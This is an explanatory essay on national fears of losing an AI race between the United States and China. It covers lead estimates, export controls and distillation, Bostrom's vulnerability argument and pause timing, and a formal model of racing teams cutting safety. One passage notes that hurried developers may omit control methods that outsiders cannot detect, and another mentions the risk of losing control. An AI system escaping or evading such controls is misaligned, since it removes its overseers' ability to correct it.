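# National fears of losing an AI race, cooperation on safety, and monitoring built in advance

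## What does it mean for a country to lose an AI race?

An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up AI development because it expects to lose something important if the other gets there first. Since the race depends on expectations, two countries can compete for a prize that turns out not to exist. In 2026, governments are most occupied with the race between the United States and China. Both countries see it as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins". The other nation could lose anything from export sales to its independence, and a government will take much greater risks to avoid some of these losses than others.

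### What it takes to compete

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150.

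Developers train such a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, measured in operations. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and that the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, nearly ninety times as many. Work on this scale needs many thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres. The best chips come mostly from the American firm Nvidia, and the data centres can draw a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Even a rich buyer needs time to build such a site. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, and the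 fastest build-out of any frontier data centre so far took about four months.

The cost keeps most states and firms out of the race. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Private investors in the United States put $285.9 billion into AI, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) sees only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing at the American frontier.

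The field behind those three is wider than the bill would suggest. Gul names more than a dozen Chinese firms with their own model families, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Training compute also doesn't determine how models rank. R1 and Grok 3, released within weeks of each other in early 2025, have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index despite a ninetyfold difference in compute.

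### What a government may fear losing

The most ordinary fear is about losing markets. American companies mostly sell access to models hosted on their own servers, while many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes the leading American labs as betting on superior hardware and China as organising around open development and rapid deployment. American firms could lose a lot of revenue if the world settles on Chinese models. But customers in this market switch quickly, so a country that loses them can also win them back. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics maker, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and Gul reports that within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

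Military advantage is a graver matter. A rival with better AI may plan, spy and fight better, and the most extreme fear is that it could find and destroy a country's nuclear weapons before the country could fire them. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks). He argues that such a strike would be enormously complex, that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. If Fearon is right, no rival can safely invade a nuclear-armed country, however far behind in AI that country falls. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what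 they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is impossible.

Exposure to cyberattack is easier to measure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no defenders, so real targets would be harder to attack. Still, a country whose rival has the better model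 has to expect intrusions through flaws that its own models cannot find. Even if it fixes the flaws afterwards, it cannot recover stolen secrets.

A country could recover from most of these losses. The fear attached to superintelligence is that it could not. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), wrote of "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", meaning the chips that AI developers already use.)

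The argument that a lead in AI could become permanent starts from the fact that AI research is itself an intellectual task. A capable enough model helps to build a better one, which helps to build the next, so the leader's pace rises. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lead is worth about eight points. Suppose that the leader's models double its pace while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year the gap is 22 points, and the follower needs another 19 months to reach the leader's current level. In that time, the leader might disable its rival's data centres, or build an economic and military superiority that the rival could never overcome.

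This chain could fail in several ways. The feedback may be weak, the follower may copy or steal what it cannot invent, and even AI much better than today's may not overcome Fearon's obstacles. Still, a government may act on the chain without thinking it likely. A government that misjudges a market can try again, but if second place in AI might be final, even a modest probability of that outcome can outweigh nearly everything else, including the danger from its own hurried work.

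### How far ahead is the United States?

A lead is how far one side's best models are ahead of the other's, usually given in months. To measure it, testers give many models the same tasks and fit a scale that rates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that succeeds half the time would succeed ten times in eleven with 400 more points. The testers then find when the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months.

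Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. The lead is longer if measured from the release of the weaker model than from the release of the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and compare the lines.

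The choice of tests matters as well. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 against Anthropic's Mythos Preview, among other American models, with these results (in per cent):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

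The first two tests have become too easy to separate the models, so a gap in per cent is a poor guide to a gap in time. Stanford's index puts the best Chinese and American models 2.7 per cent apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts them around 3 per cent apart. Both gaps are consistent with a lead of several months.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Finke's July 2026 paper also assumes a lead of about seven months, but it takes that number from Epoch AI, so the two count as one estimate. That estimate is a three-year average, and the evidence for 2026 alone is patchier. In April, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In July, Kimi K3 beat the top American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building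 the parts of a web page that users see), and Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Cyber tests of the same model a week later make that claim hard to accept.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to the same comparison because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind on narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. At the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, so either the frontier has been moving faster than its trend or the two measures are inconsistent.

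Volz and Metz wrote in September that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. The latest figure comes from DeepSeek's own researchers, who in October reportedly estimated three to six months. That figure is third-hand, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took it from the news site The Information. Six months is the best single estimate for late 2026, and anything from three to eight is defensible. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and unreleased models could make the true lead longer or shorter.

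### Chips and copied answers

The American lead depends heavily on compute. The United States has about 74 per cent of global capacity, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites, and Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will deliver more than 25 times as much AI compute this year as those of Huawei, China's main supplier. Export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad without a government licence, are meant to preserve this lead. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have worked around them by smuggling chips and by remotely using hardware in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote use. Data centres that run advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and the rule adds licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia,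 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Distillation is another way to make up for missing chips. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The method is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do. People disagree about how much it has helped China. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official calls industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while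 two people who know the Chinese developers' work call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal. Z.ai has missed its November date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute. DeepSeek's researchers thought the American lead could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. So the lead depends partly on policy. But each stronger model that an American company sells also helps rivals catch up, because it gives them better outputs to train on.

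### Arms races and races between companies

In an arms race, states build up weapons against each other. Some AI development fits that description, but private companies build AI mostly for civilian customers, and the same model that drafts contracts for a law firm can also help a military planner. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this mix of civilian and military uses puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to look into a rival's military and economic secrets to check that it was keeping to a limit. Arms races also have no natural end, whereas those who fear a permanent loss think an AI race ends at superintelligence.

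Companies also race one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for customers and investors, and Gul describes Chinese firms as competing with one another as fiercely as with foreign ones. This competition would continue even if the United States and China settled all their differences. A government can slow the companies on its own territory by law, but no authority stands above two governments, so a race between states is much harder to stop. The race between states also protects companies from regulation. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump resisted stronger regulation of American AI, arguing that it could let China pull ahead.

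### Why safety work can cost time

Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous abilities, tries to trick it into misbehaving, retrains it to fix any faults and tests it again. This work takes skilled people and compute away from the next model, and sometimes the developer should hold the model back. A developer with a six-month lead that spends two extra months on testing loses a third of its lead to a rival that skips the tests. Some safety work helps sell the model, since businesses will not buy one that strangers can easily hijack. Developers have less commercial reason to take precautions against rare disasters, which customers do not notice and rivals can omit.

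Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that companies are already cutting corners under this pressure. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the most dangerous period is a long approach to AGI in which governments have to guess at each other's progress, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Her argument depends on openness as much as speed, but a government that fears losing has reasons to hide its progress.

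## What did Bostrom warn that frightened states might do?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a government could knowingly gamble with everyone's lives for reasons that most other governments would understand. Leaders who are not fanatics could go ahead with a dangerous technology because they fear what a rival will do if they hold back.

### The argument

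Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

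Bostrom calls the world as it is now the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have varied motives. A great many want money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who would do the damage in such a world, and why.

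| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few individuals or small groups | Hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": the side that launches its nuclear weapons first survives | A few powerful actors, mostly states | Strong incentives, such as fear of the other side's strike |
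| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Small private gains |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Researchers taking ordinary care | They misjudge the danger |

An AI race belongs in the same category as Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to retaliate after an attack, largely because nobody could find and sink all of the other side's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and that launches had been very hard to detect. The side that fired first would then have come through fairly well and destroyed the other. Fear that the other side was about to attack could have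 been enough to start a war that neither wanted.

Ordinary motives matter because so few actors have the power to do the damage. If millions of people could destroy a city, a tiny fraction with murderous aims would be enough for a catastrophe. Only a handful of governments could launch a large nuclear attack, so the world could live with the danger if only one leader in a million would choose to. A Type-2a vulnerability arises when the situation gives almost any leader a reason to use such power, so replacing a bad leader with a normal one doesn't remove it. Better relations might, because Bostrom's argument assumes an ordinary amount of mistrust between states. He remarks that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

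Bostrom's remedy is "effective global governance", meaning some body that can make states keep to a ban. Closer surveillance of citizens would do little good when the state itself is the danger. He writes that the solution becomes trivial once such a body exists, but this is nearly true by definition and leaves open how rivals would create one. He concedes that a world government in the wrong hands could permanently end political progress. He also allows that a single dominant superpower could enforce a ban, so the argument doesn't by itself favour treaties over supremacy. Because agreements take years to negotiate, he argues that some governance mechanisms may have to exist before the danger is clear.

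### Castle Bravissimo

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the form of lithium they were counting on, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had earlier made a similar mistake about whether the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. He calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo". He thinks it is unclear how much of the disaster in the original version of the scenario would have come from bad luck and how much from a failure to coordinate.

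He then changes the case to show how rivalry can affect the decision. In the new version, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, know of a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would end all life. Ten more years of study would show whether the true chance is zero or one. They would presumably want humanity to wait. But they would also fear that Germany had an advanced project and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might decide to test.

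The 1 per cent here measures ignorance of a physical fact. If nuclear explosions ignite the air, the first test kills everyone, whoever carries it out. If they don't, every test is safe in this respect. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Germany waits | Germany tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | No risk, and study settles the matter | 1 per cent risk, and Germany alone has the bomb |
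| United States tests | 1 per cent risk, and the United States alone has the bomb | 1 per cent risk, and both have the bomb |

If the Americans are certain that Germany will test, their own test adds no danger. Suppose instead, using invented odds, that they put the chance of a German test at one in two, and that testing first would certainly prevent a German monopoly. Waiting would halve the risk of extinction, to 0.5 per cent, but leave an even chance that Hitler alone gets the bomb. Testing is then the better choice if they think a Nazi monopoly would be more than about a hundredth as bad as the end of all life. If the chance of a German test were one in ten, the monopoly would have to be more than about an eleventh as bad, and plenty of reasonable people in 1942 would have thought it was.

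Bostrom decides whether such a disaster is bad luck by asking what the same people would have done if they had been able to coordinate. If they would have gone ahead anyway, believing that the benefits outweighed the risk, he calls it bad luck and classes the case as Type-0. In the 1 per cent version, they would have waited ten years and then built the bomb only if it was safe. They can't do that because neither side can count on the other to wait, so Bostrom classes the case as Type-2a even though nobody intends any harm. In a footnote, he cites the race to superintelligence as a real-world example, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone who will take greater risks.

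### What the bomb's makers believed in 1942

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger.

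Meanwhile their colleague Hans Bethe did the calculation. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told the journalist John Horgan that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. A later report by Teller and two others compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The loss was always larger, so the reaction would die out. This was still theory, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for the purpose in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke report that those measurements showed fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. The measurements came about ten years after Teller raised the question, and several years after the first bomb test in July 1945.

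So the Americans went ahead before the evidence was complete, but at a risk far below 1 per cent. How much risk they would have accepted is uncertain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Bostrom's 1 per cent is more than 3,000 times as high. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Bethe dismissed the threshold as a misunderstanding because he thought ignition was impossible.

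If Buck's report is right, Compton would have refused the gamble in Castle Bravissimo. But he and Oppenheimer kept working on the bomb while they checked for a catastrophic flaw, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. This supports the milder half of Bostrom's story, that fear of a rival can keep a project going during such a check. It doesn't show that they would have continued if they had found a flaw.

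### The earlier warning in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had already applied this worry to AI in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, each may cut back on safety to improve its chance of winning. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he hoped collaboration would slow progress, reduce the damage done by the rivalry itself, spread the benefits to more people, and lead developers to take more care and share ideas about safety.

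Bostrom thought that collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most from working alone. But few people take a project seriously at that stage, so he proposed starting modestly with the "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One member of the reading group objected that everyone would support the principle until they gained an advantage. A statement of principle can't prevent that, which may be why Bostrom emphasized enforcement so much in his 2019 paper.

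According to the guide, even a selfish developer has a reason to take some precautions, because it wins nothing if it destroys the world. It may accept a smaller chance of winning in order to keep the world safe. Racing still makes developers take less care than they would all like, and Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman wrote a model to calculate how much less. Miles Brundage, whose comments the guide reprints, thought the basic picture too simple because many researchers might care about safety for its own sake and customers might reward careful companies. He has more recently taken the gloomier view that companies are already cutting corners.

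Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that, besides cutting research and testing, a hurried developer may avoid methods of control that use a lot of compute or make the AI perform worse. Outsiders would find it hard to notice that these methods were missing, because a model can do well on every public test without them.

### When a pause helps, and when it backfires

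Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) complicates the case for rivals agreeing to wait. It considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. Waiting harms some of them, because they will die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. That holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

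A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, once safety work has reduced the risk. In the paper's simplest model of this choice, the best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk if the launch happens today and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. A risk of 20 per cent that halves every year justifies a wait of about two and a half years, which brings the risk down to a little over 3 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent justifies no wait at all, unless safety work removes more than about 90 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

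That result changes how Castle Bravissimo applies to AI. Superintelligence, unlike the bomb, might lengthen people's lives, and in this model more than a fifth of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Two governments that cared only about living people, and that could coordinate perfectly, would go ahead at a risk of 1 per cent. If disaster followed, it would count as bad luck by Bostrom's 2019 test. The AI race is a coordination failure in his sense only if the risk is high enough, or safety work fast enough, that both sides would choose to wait if they could. People who also care about future generations would wait far longer, and Bostrom has argued elsewhere that very long delays can be right from their point of view.

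Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is just after developers have a system capable of AGI. He expects safety work to go fastest then, because developers can study the actual system and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. His motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

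This advice is awkward for rivals because it tells the leader to pause when the prize is closest and the other side is most afraid. A leader can pause alone by using up its lead, and Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no treaty and ends when a competitor catches up. An American lead of about six months might cover the weeks or months of very rapid progress, but not the whole year that follows. He suggests that if the two countries were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

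A badly run pause could leave the world worse off than no pause. Bostrom's long list of ways this could happen includes several that bear directly on rivalry:

- The campaign for a pause draws attention to how much AI matters strategically, and governments compete harder.
- Some parties to an agreement cheat by moving their work into secret programmes.
- Countries accuse each other of cheating, and the accusations lead to conflict.
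- An exemption for national security pushes AI work from companies into the military.
- The pause comes too early, people decide that it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.

Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The list is still a useful check on proposals for a pause, because most of the items depend on how a government designs the pause and when it begins.

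*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race between several powers as "global Russian roulette" and suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison and prefers that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. Unlike the patient, however, the powers in a race can't each choose when to take the risk, because whoever is least willing to wait decides for everyone.

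### What the argument has to assume

Hitler is a vivid but unrepresentative example in Castle Bravissimo. If he would have ignored a 1 per cent risk, the two sides had no shared wish to wait, and only force could have stopped him. But it is uncertain whether he would have ignored it. According to Nautilus, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star.

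The argument also applies to two cautious governments, as long as each expects the other to carry on. Secrecy alone can create that expectation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose progress becomes visible to rivals only after a delay. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to break a shared slowdown, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. A firm can also gain by seeming reckless. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) extends its model of a race to include "crazy" rivals, building on 1982 work by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. In their model, a firm that competitors suspect of being irrational can scare them off, so a rational firm has a reason to act irrationally.

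Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary people also act this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their willingness to take risks did not alone explain the pattern. Playing a simplified game is very different from governing with a cabinet and military advisers, but the result fits Bostrom's claim that the situation can matter more than the character of the people in it.

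The most important assumption is that holding back will not persuade the rival to hold back too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the incentives favour racing only if the opponent also races, and that an opponent is substantially less likely to race against a country that refrains. It takes no position on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race regardless, which is the situation that Bostrom's Americans feared. Much therefore depends on how far Beijing and Washington respond to each other's choices.

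Even if a rival is certain to race, a government that joins in could nearly double the danger. If two separately built AI systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. The bomb was different, because a second nuclear test would have added no risk of igniting the air.

The argument can hold even if the winner does not take everything. In "safe first strike", the main attraction of attacking is that it removes the fear of being attacked. The risk worth running depends on how bad the feared loss is. In the earlier sum, with even odds that the rival goes ahead, a 1 per cent risk of extinction was worth running to avoid a loss about a hundredth as bad as extinction. A 10 per cent risk would require a loss about a ninth as bad. Lost export sales are far less serious than that, though a government might think that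 permanent subjugation is bad enough. So the closer an AI race is to winner-takes-all, the more danger a frightened government could rationally accept. It could also be wrong about what winning would bring, as the monopoly that the Manhattan Project won for the United States lasted four years.

Bostrom's case assumes that everyone has the same estimate of the risk, and this is where it differs most from AI. His 2026 tables cover initial risks from 1 to 99 per cent, and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain. When estimates differ this much, the most optimistic developer tends to move first. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone has the same goals, a bad decision becomes likely once enough people can each make it alone. If five developers each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a system safe,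 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches it is 67 per cent.

A government that sincerely believes the risk is negligible would go ahead even if it completely trusted its rival, so better evidence would help more than a treaty. Bethe's 1942 calculation persuaded the colleagues who saw it, but Compton, who according to Bethe never saw it, kept worrying. The physicists could settle most of the question by comparing energy gained with energy lost, but AI researchers have no comparison that simple. A government afraid of falling behind also has a motive to believe whoever gives it the lowest estimate of the risk.

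## How does the fear of being overtaken lead to less safety?

Rivals who agree exactly on how dangerous a technology is can still take fewer precautions than any of them would like. Economists explain this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. When everyone at a concert stands up, they see no better than if they had all stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage. In a race, each side may trim its safety work a little because the others are trimming theirs, until the extra danger from another cut would cancel out the extra chance of winning.

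In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated the point at which competing teams stop cutting safety. Their model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models of AI races extend it or were built to challenge it.

### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

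A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats a fully careful one whatever their capabilities. If µ is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of capability.

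Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. Imagine that one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth es, the difference between s and (1 − e)s. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and those wins are now more likely by ε to end in disaster. The gain, εes/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

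s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions.

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. The simplest case has two teams and full enmity. Suppose that the rival always sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is then also half its capability, so it could be anywhere from 0 to µ/2. A team that aims for a score of b wins with probability 2b/µ, and its AI works with probability x − b. The product of the two is largest when b is x/2, which means choosing a safety level of x/2. Halving is therefore the best reply to halving, and neither team wants to change. For any number of teams and any enmity, the same reasoning gives

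s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again with a limit of 1. Weak teams take the least care.

In the final case, everyone knows everything. The strongest team leads the second by a gap, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore doesn't overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses safety Δ/e, or full precautions if the gap is at least e.

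### Two teams, then five

With full enmity and µ = 1.5, two teams with no information both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them averages 0.5. The leader's safety averages slightly less than that, because widening the gap beyond 1 doesn't increase safety, and the risk is 52 per cent.

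With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it loses less by being careless. Safety falls to 0.3 in the no-information case. It averages about 0.25 in the other two cases, because teams that know their own strength expect more competition, and the top two of five tend to be close in strength. The table gives the risk of disaster, in per cent, for this case and two variations.

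| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Teams | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 52 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 40 | 58 | 54 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 54 |

In the first and last columns, the risk depends only on the ratio µ/e, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the weight of capability. More teams mean more danger everywhere in the table. In the model, more teams reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and µ is high, because a disaster then requires every team to be weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At an enmity of 0.5, this happens once µ passes about 3.8.

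When teams know only their own capability, some risk surprisingly remains even as enmity goes to zero. At µ = 1.5, two teams that barely care who wins still run a risk of about 15 per cent. The weakest possible team can win only by dropping all precautions. A slightly stronger team would rather win with a little care than let the weakest team win with none, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn. This explanation depends on the highest score winning for certain, so it no longer holds once luck plays a part.

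### Why knowing more can raise the danger

In another example with full enmity and µ = 1.5, two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. Before either knows its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25 per cent. Once each learns its own capability, the weaker team expects to lose. Precautions that matter only if it wins now seem hardly worth taking, so it drops to 0.45. The stronger team knows that a weaker rival may reason this way, so it drops to 0.6, and the risk rises to 40 per cent. Even a team with the highest possible capability would choose 0.75, the same level it would have chosen without knowing its capability.

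Next, each team learns the other's capability. The gap is 0.3, so if the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, its rival would be tempted to undercut it. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, and the risk jumps to 70 per cent. If the rival's capability had been 0.1, the gap would have been 1.1, the leader could have taken full precautions, and the risk would have been zero.

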